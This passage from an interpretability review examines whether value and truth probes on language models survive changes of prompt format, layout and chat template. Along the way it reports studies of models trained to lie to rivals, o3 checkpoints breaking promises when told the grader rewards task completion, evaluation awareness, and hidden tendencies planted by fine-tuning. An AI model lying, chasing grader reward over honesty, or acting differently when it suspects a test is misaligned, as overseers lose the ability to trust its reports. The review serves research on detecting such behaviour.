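4. They repeated the tracing with a version of the prompt that asked for a label, usually "Yes" or "No", and looked for the parts that both versions used.

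When Gemma-3-12B judged grammar, the rating and yes-or-no versions of the task involved 17 attention heads in total. Three were in both versions, nine only in the rating version, and five only in the yes-or-no version. Feldhus and colleagues call the shared part the "Latent Evaluator" and the rest "Task Formatters". The shared parts lie mostly in the middle and later layers, and the format-specific parts tend to come last.

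Removing the shared part destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, it also damaged their answers to knowledge questions, though less than removing the same number of random parts did in all but one test. This suggests that the shared part does something specific to judging. Gemma-3-12B was the exception, with a much larger loss of knowledge.

### Moving activations between formats

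If the shared part holds a judgment that doesn't depend on the format, its activations should work in either format. The researchers recorded these activations while a model rated an item highly, then pasted them into a yes-or-no prompt about an item the model would have rejected. The table shows how often this changed the answer to the positive label.

| Model | Similarity | Grammar | Helpfulness | Logic | Positive review |
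|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100%* | 100% | 99.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 91.7%* | 41.2% | 4.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.0% | 14.9% | 7.7%* | 3.7% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.8% | 0% | 5.3%* | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 25.0%* | 22.2%* | 4.2% | 0% |

Results with an asterisk come from 26 pairs or fewer. Six of the 24 rates are above 90%, but 11 are below 10%.

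In the successful cases, the model answered with a label that suited the new format, never with the number 5. The pasted activations therefore seem to carry something like approval, which the rest of the network turns into a word that fits the prompt. The near-perfect rates for Qwen2.5-7B would be stronger evidence with a control that pastes activations from a low-rated item, which should leave the answer at "No". Without that control, the results don't rule out that the transfer pushes the model towards "Yes" regardless of the original judgment.

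The size of the shared part may also matter. In the removal experiment, it consisted of ten components in Qwen2.5-7B, two in Qwen2.5-14B and three in Gemma-3-27B, so the transfer may have replaced much more of Qwen2.5-7B's computation. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B had eight shared components and its answer rarely changed.

### A stable judgment or two different codes

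Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the models form a stable judgment but that the later parts, which turn it into an answer, are fragile. The logic task fits this account, since it had three possible labels instead of two and the transfer almost always failed except on Qwen2.5-7B. In late layers of Gemma-3-27B, probability was spread over all three labels for logic but concentrated on one for similarity, where the transfer worked.

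They concede that a failed transfer could also mean that the activations in the shared part are specific to the format. The same component can encode value differently in different prompts. For example, an attention head might represent a good sentence as (1, 0) when the model has to give a rating and as (0, 1) when it has to answer yes or no. Tracing would show that the head matters in both formats, but a frozen probe trained on one would fail on the other.

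Their steering results fit this alternative better. They calculated the average difference in the shared part's activations between good and bad items on one task, then added it to the activations on prompts about another task. A direction from ratings of grammar raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating of similarity from 2.86 to 4.95. But a direction from yes-or-no judgments of similarity lowered that average to 2.08, even though the task was the same. On the other four models, the same test changed the average rating by −0.66 to +0.43.

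The model seems to have represented the judgment differently in the yes-or-no prompts, which would explain this failure. Fragility in the model's later parts doesn't easily explain it, because those parts had to produce a similarity rating in both cases and responded well to the direction from grammar. Alternatively, the researchers may have added the vectors in the wrong places, since they matched token positions by counting from the end of the prompt, and the yes-or-no prompt ends with different words.

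Pasting activations in the other direction, from a yes-or-no prompt into a rating prompt, also gave weak results. The expected rating rose for most pairs in 17 of 24 combinations of model and task, but in all but two combinations, the model's top answer rose to 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of pairs. On Qwen2.5-7B, where the original transfer had worked best, the average grammar rating fell by 0.64. Feldhus and colleagues expected small effects because a rating prompt has five competing answers. That could explain why the top answer rarely changed, but not why the average grammar rating fell.

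They say in their abstract that the judgment can be read out whatever output format the prompt requests, but they tested their readouts only on rating prompts. One readout was a ridge probe similar to those in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which trained probes on a model's activations while it judged a response. In all five models, this probe agreed with human ratings better than the model's top answer did on similarity (for example, 0.887 against 0.707 on Llama-3.1-8B), but slightly worse on reviews. So the printed rating sometimes loses information that the activations contain, but these results don't show that one probe would work in both formats.

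The results apply only partly to values. Judging grammar or similarity means applying a standard that most readers share, and a model can do it without favouring anything. Feldhus and colleagues leave highly subjective judgments to future research. The grammar direction also raised helpfulness ratings to nearly 5, so it may represent general approval, or just a tendency to give high numbers. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some models mix up different kinds of good. One of its tests used 68 sentences based on 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and varied the grammar independently of the morality. A value probe tested across formats needs a similar check, since it might track only general approval, much as Lu's axis seemed to track general agreement.

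### When the question changes the readout

In *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026), the question itself changed what the probe measured. Most of the experiments so far read activations after a question, on the assumption that the question reveals what the probe measures without changing it. Martorell and Bianchi trained probes for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. These states are closer to moods than to values, and the researchers take no position on whether the models feel anything.

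Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate one of its states from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it couldn't affect later turns. They read the probe in three places: over the model's reply before the question, at the first token of its answer, and at the first token of its next ordinary reply in a copy of the conversation without the question. The last two readings are both at the first token of a reply, so the difference between them should come from the preceding user message.

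The question shifted the readout by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's previous reply, which has nothing to do with mood, shifted it by the same amount.

The rating question also changed which conversations had high readouts. Refitting the offset b can't correct this, because it only corrects a shift of the same size in every conversation. The readouts had a median correlation of 0.50 between one ordinary reply and the next, but only 0.12 between the answer to the rating question and the next ordinary reply.

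The model's ratings matched probe readouts taken after the question much better than those taken before it. Where ratings and readouts were significantly and positively related, the readout after the question explained 13.6% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.0% for the readout before it. Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the readouts before the question fell. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that such ratings shouldn't count as measurements of the model's state before the question.

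The better match between the probe and the rating may be partly circular, as the paper acknowledges. The model computes its rating from the activations at the same token where the probe reads, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give. When the model was about to answer the question about length instead, the readout was much less closely related to the mood rating. That fits this explanation, but also a real change in state. In steering tests, adding a probe direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings aren't independent of the probe directions. But the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to all of the others in only nine of the 32.

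It is also unclear whether the shift comes from the question or the answer format, because all the questions required a single number and the ordinary messages rarely would. Repeating the questions but requesting a sentence would help separate the two. If most of the shift then disappeared, a value probe would have the same problem with any questionnaire that requires a digit.

STONIC's readings before the answer still have this problem because they come after the instruction to rate or choose. A researcher can avoid it by putting the item first and reading the probe at the item's last token. The models discussed here process text from left to right, so the activations at that token don't depend on the question or answer format that follows. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, however, a probe fitted to the end of the proposed answer, before any question, predicted correctness less well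 than one fitted just before the reply (AUROC 0.741 versus 0.818).

Reading a value probe at the item would guarantee the same readout in every answer format, even if the probe were useless or the model's preference did depend on the format. The researcher would still have to check whether the readout predicts what the model then rates, chooses or writes.

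## Experiments that vary prompt layout and chat template

A probe can score perfectly on its test data by learning only the layout of the prompts if all the positive examples have one layout and all the negative examples have another. The clearest demonstration comes from probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it or using it for ordinary work. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and real chat requests, which are laid out very differently. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether such a probe detects the context or just the format of a benchmark.

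### Chat requests laid out as exam questions

Devbunova collected four sets of prompts, so that both contexts appeared in both layouts.

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Chat requests that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Free-form layout | Opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue | Opening requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

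The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chat requests 113, so a probe could have told them apart by length alone. Devbunova therefore sampled chat requests to match the lengths of the benchmark questions, and used 1,076 prompts of each kind. The probes were logistic regressions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of the prompt.

The standard probe was trained on only two of the four sets, the benchmark questions and the unaltered chat requests. The paired probe was trained on all four, so layout no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each layer-24 probe classified a prompt as evaluation.

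| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Chat requests | Rewritten chat requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was about 99% accurate on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on. Its average accuracy across all four sets, weighted equally, was 51%, about the same as guessing. Tone made no difference, as the probe still classed almost none of the chat requests as evaluation when DeepSeek rewrote them in academic language but left them free-form.

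The repair is less certain than it looks in the table, because context still coincides with the source of the prompts. All the ordinary requests come from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts do, so the paired probe may have learned to recognise ShareGPT's content. It also classed every MuTual line as evaluation, although the opening line of a dialogue contains little to show that it belongs to a test. The probe may have used the lines' source, or their length, since they were shorter than the other prompts. The test prompts were a held-out fifth of the same four sets, so they couldn't reveal such a shortcut.

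The standard probe's 94.5% may also be partly correct, since a person who saw a chat request rewritten with four answer options might also guess that it came from an exam. This objection matters less for values, because putting a statement into a multiple-choice question is little evidence of whether the model favours it.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models' own answers, instead of probes, on Devbunova's four sets. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, compared with 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts, so layout can cause errors in a model's answers as well as in a probe's predictions.

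In a separate test, Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on questions from another dataset and applied it, without retraining, to reworded versions of those questions. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, while the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B's answers fell from 0.575 to 0.338. But the rewording may have preserved whatever cue the probe relied on, such as the topic. The researchers also didn't try this probe on the four crossed sets.

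### Kinds of reasoning or kinds of dataset

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, describe a similar problem in probes for reasoning. They tested Qwen3-14B on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, representing deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each kind came from a single benchmark, so a probe trained to identify the benchmark would have had the same training data.

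The abduction questions had two answer options and the others had four. When Sahoo and colleagues compared only the two benchmarks with four options, accuracy was still nearly perfect, so the number of options wasn't the only cue. The benchmarks also differ in vocabulary and subject.

For their main test, the researchers used a regression to predict each activation from the benchmark's name, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted these predictions from the activations and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the separation came entirely from format.

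This test would almost certainly have given the same result even if the model did represent kinds of reasoning. Suppose one coordinate of the activations averages 2 for deduction, 0 for induction and −2 for abduction because the model reasons differently in each case. Subtracting each benchmark's average leaves an average of 0 for all three, so a linear probe has almost nothing to detect. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may remove real signal, and they leave a version without the benchmark's name to future work.

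Another of their checks also looks wrong. They report a score of 33.3% for a classifier that uses only the number of options, but it should score 67% by recognising every abduction question and giving all the others the same label.

The steering experiment provides some independent evidence. Pushing activations from one kind of reasoning towards another corrected 40% of wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions, but the experiment covered at most 15 questions. The study shows that 100% accuracy was no evidence of distinct kinds of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model lacks them.

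### Crossing layout with value

A value probe could easily fail in the same way. Suppose a researcher uses a multiple-choice questionnaire to collect statements that a model endorses, and free-text conversations to collect statements that it rejects. A probe that detects answer options would separate the two groups perfectly without detecting any value.

For example, let the first coordinate of the activations be 1 for an endorsed statement and −1 for a rejected one, and let the second be 3 for multiple choice and −3 for free text. If all the endorsed examples are multiple choice, at (1, 3), and all the rejected ones are free text, at (−1, −3), the difference of means is (2, 6). The readouts on this data are 20 and −20, so the probe separates the two classes perfectly. But an endorsed statement in free text, at (1, −3), gets −16, and a rejected statement in multiple choice, at (−1, 3), gets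 16, so the probe ranks the rejected statement above the endorsed one.

A crossed design prevents this by putting both kinds of statement in both layouts:

| | Statement the model endorses | Statement the model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | "Should a doctor tell a patient a painful truth? A: Yes. B: No." | "Should a doctor sell patients' records? A: Yes. B: No." |
| Free text | "Should a doctor tell a patient a painful truth? Answer in a few sentences." | "Should a doctor sell patients' records? Answer in a few sentences." |

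With equal numbers in each cell, the endorsed examples average (1, 0) and the rejected ones (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0) and layout cancels out. A plain difference of means requires the cells to be close to equal in size. If 90% of the endorsed examples were multiple choice and 90% of the rejected ones were free text, the direction would be (2, 4.8), and the probe would still rank endorsed free-text examples below rejected multiple-choice ones. Logistic regression handles such an imbalance better because it can learn from the exceptions.

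Experiments that vary layout should also control other features of the prompts. Endorsed and rejected statements should come from the same sources and cover the same topics, and "A" should mean "yes" in half of the prompts. How the prompts were written can also matter. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that a model's measured political stance differed by 0.42 scale points between prompts made by filling in templates and prompts written by a language model.

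The researcher should report a score for each cell, since an average over familiar combinations can hide a failure like the one Devbunova found. All versions of a statement should also be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the probe could score well on a test statement because it was trained on the same statement in the other layout.

Some statements won't fit in the table because the model's output agrees with them in one layout and disagrees in the other. One option is to train the probe only on statements that get the same answer in both layouts and test it separately on the rest.

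Crossing statements with layouts removes a shift that a layout adds to every statement, but it doesn't show that the model represents values the same way in both layouts. If endorsement lies along (1, 0) in multiple choice and (0, 1) in free text, crossed training gives a direction close to (1, 1), which works in both but may fail for ratings. A better test would leave one layout out of training and then apply the frozen probe to it.

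An alternative to crossing is to keep the layout constant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts, matched on task and similar in length and style. One prompt in each pair reads like a request from a user, and the other refers to a test or benchmark. A probe trained on these pairs can't learn layout, but it might learn to detect words like "benchmark". The training also doesn't teach the probe to ignore layout, so it may still fail when the layout changes.

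### When two labels always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies truth probes and shows how much a crossed design can help. It uses the term "perfect aliasing" for two labels that agree on every training example. The prompt tells the model whether a secret bit is 0 or 1, and the model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival.

In conversations with an ally, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be measuring either. In conversations with a rival, the two answers are always opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the true answer and the expected answer must add up to 1.

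Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play this game until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 at detecting the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The letters standing for 0 and 1 changed on every trial, so neither probe could rely on a fixed output letter. But the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may read a copy of the bit from the prompt.

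The same study shows that refit probes can mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals and refitted a probe on each variant's ally conversations. In conversations with rivals, the refit probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant, the refit probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both had perfect AUROCs on ally conversations. A bad score from a refit probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone. Each refit also needs crossed training data.

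Training a value probe on many prompt layouts does not establish whether it tracks what the chat model favours or what the user expects the model to say. The two mostly agree under ordinary conditions, so a probe trained only on such cases could track either one.

### What a chat template adds

So far, layout has meant the arrangement of the question and its options. A chat template then wraps that text in the model's conversation structure. The *chat templates* documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, a common testing tool, makes the same distinction between prompt format and template.

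Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens. A chat template turns a list of messages into one such sequence. It marks where each turn starts and ends with reserved special tokens, and it names the speaker. It can also add a "generation prompt", which opens the assistant's turn so that the model replies instead of continuing the user's message.

Chat templates differ in where they put system messages, which set general instructions for a conversation. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* describes a format that puts them at the start of the user's first message. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes a separate system turn and different turn markers for Gemma 4. A persona prompt that looks the same in a researcher's code can therefore reach one model as a system instruction and another as the user's words.

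The end of the prompt differs too. The table lists the last five tokens, counting backwards, of a prompt that ends with a generation prompt.

| Place from the end | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A blank line | A line break |
| 2 | The marker that closes the header | The word "model" |
| 3 | The word "assistant" | The marker that opens a turn |
| 4 | The marker that opens the header | A line break |
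| 5 | The end-of-turn marker | The end-of-turn marker |

A probe that reads the third token from the end gets a role name in Llama and a turn marker in Gemma. Jayabahu warns that this can distort comparisons between model families. The fifth token from the end happens to be the same kind of token in both models, but that doesn't help if the researcher leaves out the generation prompt. Without any template, the last token is usually the final word or punctuation mark of the question. It is safer to locate a token by its role, such as "the end-of-turn marker after the user's message", than by its distance from the end.

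Software errors can look like template effects. Hugging Face warns that some tokenizers add special tokens that the template already contains, and that duplicates can make a model perform worse. Anyone comparing templates should check the tokens that the model actually receives.

Even at the right token, earlier text may affect a probe. At the last token of a statement, the question after it has no effect, but the markup before it can. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that when truth probes were refitted with unrelated text before each statement, their directions had low cosine similarity to the originals in most layers. Instructions to judge truth changed the directions even more, although they had the same number of tokens as the unrelated text. The refitted probes still separated true from false statements, but a frozen probe might not have.

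### Changing the token, then the template

Researchers often start using a chat template and a new reading position at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separates their effects in an experiment on truth probes in Llama-3.3-70B.

The researchers trained the probes on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, then tested them on chat answers to 1,486 questions. The model answered each question correctly as a helpful assistant and incorrectly as one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther. The probe had to give the correct answer a higher readout than the incorrect one.

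The scores below are AUROCs. In the first column, each answer follows the system prompt that produced it, so the prompt alone reveals which answer is correct, as layout revealed the label in Devbunova's two sets. In the second column, both answers follow the persona's prompt. In the other three columns, the false answer is the more likely one, the one a persona believes, or the one that follows a formatting instruction.

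| Probe | Own prompt | Persona's prompt | False answer more likely | False answer fits persona's belief | False answer follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, last token of the statement | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Plain statements, end-of-turn token | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.923 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
| Statements in a chat, end-of-turn token | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
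| The same, plus questions that demand a false answer | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Moving the probe to the end-of-turn token raised the first two scores by 0.272 and 0.291. Adding the template then lowered them by 0.001 and 0.013. Von Klinski and colleagues say that the template improved performance, but it did so only on the tests involving likelihood and the persona's belief.

One reason for the gain may be that the end-of-turn token is identical in every example, so activations there can differ only because of the preceding text. Activations at the last token of a statement also reflect the meaning of that token.

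In the second row, a probe trained on plain statements ranked the personas' answers about as well as one trained on chats. This is encouraging for invariance, because the test answers were all in chats. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the template, because the plain statements still included its end-of-turn token and the chat version added a user's request to state a fact.

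The gain may also be specific to Llama. On two Gemma models, the researchers changed the token and the template together, so it is unclear which change lowered the scores. On Gemma 3 27B, the score with each answer's own prompt fell from 0.840 to 0.735, and the score with the persona's prompt fell from 0.823 to 0.668. On Gemma 4 31B, the score with each answer's own prompt rose from 0.625 to 0.672, but the score with the persona's prompt fell from 0.626 to 0.215.

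On Llama, the change in the last row of the table made a bigger difference than the template. In one example from the instruction test, the system prompt asks for a number in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The first three probes nearly always gave the higher score to the wrong answer that followed the instruction. Adding training questions where the system prompt demanded a false answer fixed this, because the true answer was no longer always the one that followed instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores are partly by design, since they chose this training data to remove those particular shortcuts.

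A value probe may need the same treatment, because the vectors that Han and colleagues built from prompted values also seemed to contain a large component for following instructions.

### Switching the template on and off

Removing the chat template can change a model's replies as well as a probe's accuracy. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight chat-trained models with 1 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "What does it feel like to be you?" Each model was tested with and without its template, and the base versions got the same questions as plain text. An AI judge recorded whether each reply contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just an AI", or a claim to have experiences.

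| Model and input | Replies with disclaimers | Replies claiming experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Chat-trained model, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Chat-trained model, chat template | 53% | 1% |

The template increased disclaimers and reduced claims of experience in all eight models. The second and third rows use the same weights, so the difference between them must come from the input.

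Maczan then used the difference of means to find a direction behind the disclaimers in three of the models. Adding this direction at a middle layer made the models disclaim more, even without a template:

| Model | No template | No template, direction added | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% | 50% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 75% | 75% |

Maczan concludes that the template acts like adding a fixed vector inside the model. The close match for Llama and Gemma is weak evidence for this, because the direction comes from disclaimers and would probably produce more of them however the template works. The rate also depends on the steering strength, which Maczan chose after trying several values. A better test would compare the direction with the change in activations when the template is switched on. On Qwen, a random direction of the same size lowered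 disclaimers by 25 percentage points, which makes the result for that model harder to interpret.

The direction also accounts for only part of the template's effect. Subtracting it reduced disclaimers but mostly left claims of experience unchanged. The two ways of speaking had separate directions, with cosine similarities of 0.17 to 0.44.

For a value probe, the overall shift in activations may matter more. Maczan averaged the activations for each condition and drew a line from the base model's average to that of the chat-trained model with its template. Without the template, the chat-trained model was on average only 38% of the way along this line. If a value probe's direction overlaps with the line, removing the template will shift the probe's readouts.

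These experiments concern how models describe themselves, which chat training often teaches directly. Opinions about doctors or taxes might depend much less on the template.

### A nuisance or a different speaker

Some researchers leave out the chat template because it worsens their results. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying it lowered accuracy on mathematics problems in all six models tested. *LLM DNA* (2025), which traces how models are related by comparing their outputs, reports that omitting it improved accuracy by 1–3% and made comparisons between chat and base models fairer. These are good reasons to omit the template in those studies, but they don't show that it has no effect on what a model favours.

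Without the chat template, a chat model may stop answering as an assistant. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models neutral openings such as "Let's think step by step." With a template, the output was often a question about what the user wanted to think through, while without one the models continued the text as programming problems, fiction, religious writing or exam questions. In Maczan's study, Gemma's untemplated reply about its feelings reads more like a poem than an answer. The "I" in such a text could be a fictional narrator, so a preference the probe detects there might be the narrator's.

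This resembles the effect of a persona prompt on a preference probe, where the readout should change if the preferences do. Averaging the readouts would then be a mistake. If the readout for a statement is 1.4 when the assistant is speaking and −0.6 when the model is continuing a story, the average of 0.4 matches neither value.

Other template changes are probably nuisances. An extra line break shouldn't change who is speaking, and neither should moving a neutral system message into the user's turn on a model that accepts either placement. Averaging over such versions is reasonable, and a value probe should stay within its margin on each of them. But if the template comes from another model family, the model may treat the unfamiliar markers as ordinary text, so a failure there is weak evidence of how the probe would do in normal use.

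The model's choices can help distinguish the two cases. Suppose the model, with its template, agrees 90% of the time that a doctor should tell a painful truth, and the probe's readout is 1.4. If the readout falls to 0.3 without the template but the model still agrees 88% of the time, the probe has probably failed. If agreement also falls, to 40%, the probe may be correctly reading the values of a different speaker. Models don't always answer the question without the template, so a researcher might have to compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of counting replies. None of the template studies described here checked a value probe against the model's choices in this way.

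## What can stand in for a model's real values

Researchers can check a truth probe's readout for "Paris is in France" against a map, but they have no similar reference for a value probe. The only evidence of what a model favours is what it writes and does, and both change with wording and format. Developers publish the values they want a model to have, but the model may not have learned them.

Invariance can't stand in for a model's real values, because a readout can stay the same when the wording changes without measuring what the model favours. Zhang and colleagues trained a curiosity probe on abstract descriptions of curiosity, then applied it to stories. The probe gave higher readouts for stories that illustrate curiosity than for stories about other values. In one of the curiosity stories, children spend hours deciphering an old diary, and the word "curiosity" never appears. Going from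 a definition to a story is a much bigger change than a paraphrase, but the probe still detects curiosity only as a topic of the text.

A probe's readout can also change with the situation and still be right. A model might favour telling a patient a painful truth during a consultation, but not minutes before surgery. A probe that gave the same readout in both situations would be wrong about at least one of them.

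### Answers and choices

The simplest substitute for a record of the model's real values is its own answers to value questions. If a probe's readouts match those answers, the probe has found something related to how the model answers. But the answers may not come from any representation of the model's values. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) argues that a model asked about its beliefs probably won't consult an internal representation of them. It only needs to give a reasonable reply that fits its training. The same could be true of values.

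Self-descriptions can also differ from behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a gap between 25 models' answers about their own personalities and ratings of 2,500 of their responses. But personality traits aren't values, and with only 25 models a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level.

Predicting unseen choices is a harder test, and Gilg and colleagues' preference probe passes it. This shows that the activations contain information about what the model will choose, but not that the model uses this information to choose. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference with a forecaster whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. The forecaster predicts prices well by reversing every tip, but the uncle doesn't believe these predictions or invest on them. Similarly, a value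 probe could predict many of the model's choices just by detecting harm, because the model tends to reject harmful requests.

Good predictions also don't show which property the probe has learned. Researchers can train truth probes only on sentences they can label with confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that in such sentences, truth coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. For value probes, the most worrying overlap is between what the model favours and what an assistant is expected to say, because chat training rewards expected replies.

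Suppose one researcher labels 1,000 statements by what the model favours, and another labels them by what an assistant is expected to say. If all the labels match, both researchers get the same probe, which would be a case of Jayabahu's perfect aliasing. Even a perfect score on a million more statements where the labels match couldn't show which property the probe had learned.

When two labels coincide in a probe's training data, the probe may not learn the intended one. Jayabahu trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same game with different training settings. One learned to lie to every rival, while the other gave rivals the same answer whatever the truth was. Probes for the true answer, trained only on conversations with allies, had AUROCs of 0.056 on the first version's conversations with rivals and 0.815 on the second's. The true answer and the expected answer coincided perfectly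 in both training sets, but the first probe behaved as if it had learned the expected answer and the second as if it had learned the truth.

Jayabahu could create cases where the two labels differ because the game had a secret bit with a known value. A researcher studying values has no comparable record of what the model really values, and needs one to label cases where the model favours something unexpected.

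### Changing only what is expected

One partial solution is to change what the model expects to be rewarded for and see what else changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied this method to behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. When the automated grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers' intentions behaves just like one that seeks reward from the grader. They therefore fine-tuned two copies of each model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

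They then gave the models a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the result may not apply to the released model. The documents also seem to have changed more than beliefs about the grader. On the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

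A researcher could apply a frozen value probe to both copies. If its readout for keeping promises rose and fell with the documents' claims about the grader, the probe would seem to track what is rewarded. But it could still be tracking values, because a model might favour the grader's approval for its own sake. What the model favours would then be the same as what it expects to be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish favouring approval for its own sake from seeking it as a means to something else.

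### Planting a value

A more direct approach is to give the model a value, so that the correct probe result is known. The quickest way is to use a prompt, such as Gilg and colleagues' "You adore cheese" prompts. But the prompt contains the value the probe is supposed to find, and a capable model may suspect a test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

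Fine-tuning can give a model a known value without stating it in the prompt. Researchers call a model trained to have a known trait a "model organism", but the training doesn't always work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 model organisms from AuditBench, a collection of models with documented hidden tendencies. To pass, a model had to show its tendency on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to exceed the rate of the control model, Qwen3-14B, by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed, so a probe that finds no planted trait in one of the other six may be correct.

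A model organism also has to resemble an ordinary model in other ways. According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), earlier studies usually measured whether the planted behaviour appeared, but few checked whether the activations stayed natural. This matters for probes because they might detect traces of the fine-tuning instead of the value. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found such a trace in the answers of models with implanted false facts. Asking a model whether it had any "surprising beliefs" was an effective way to find the implanted fact, because of quirks in the training documents.

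A probe that works on prompted traits may also fail on trained ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 model organisms trained to assert the opposite of what they believed. When the lying was prompted, the activation probes did better on larger, more capable models, but they did much worse on the model organisms. Only an AI judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well there, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. There is a similar gap for preferences, where the Assistant probe failed on Gilg and colleagues' fine-tuned sadist. A model's ordinary values come from training, so success with prompted values is weak evidence that a probe can read those values.

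The best way to test rewording might be to fine-tune two copies of a model to hold opposite values. One copy could learn to favour candour over loyalty, and the other loyalty over candour, from documents matched in style and length. Comparing the copies' probe readouts would then mostly cancel out any trace common to both rounds of fine-tuning. If the readouts stayed distinct under every paraphrase and in every answer format, the probe would have passed a test with a known target. But the fine-tuned values might be simpler and easier to read than the model's other values.

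### Steering

Steering addresses the problem in the story about the uncle, because it tests whether the model's choices respond to the probe direction. Gilg and colleagues' direction passes this test on Gemma. But directions that represent only the topic of a value can also steer a model.

Moral Foundations Theory, a widely used theory in psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, for example, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a difference-of-means direction for each concern by comparing scenarios about it with other scenarios. The labels record which concern a scenario involves, not what the model favours. Even so, adding the directions to the models' activations shifted their moral judgments in predictable ways. Adding the loyalty direction may make a model give loyalty more weight in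 a decision even if the model usually gives it little weight.

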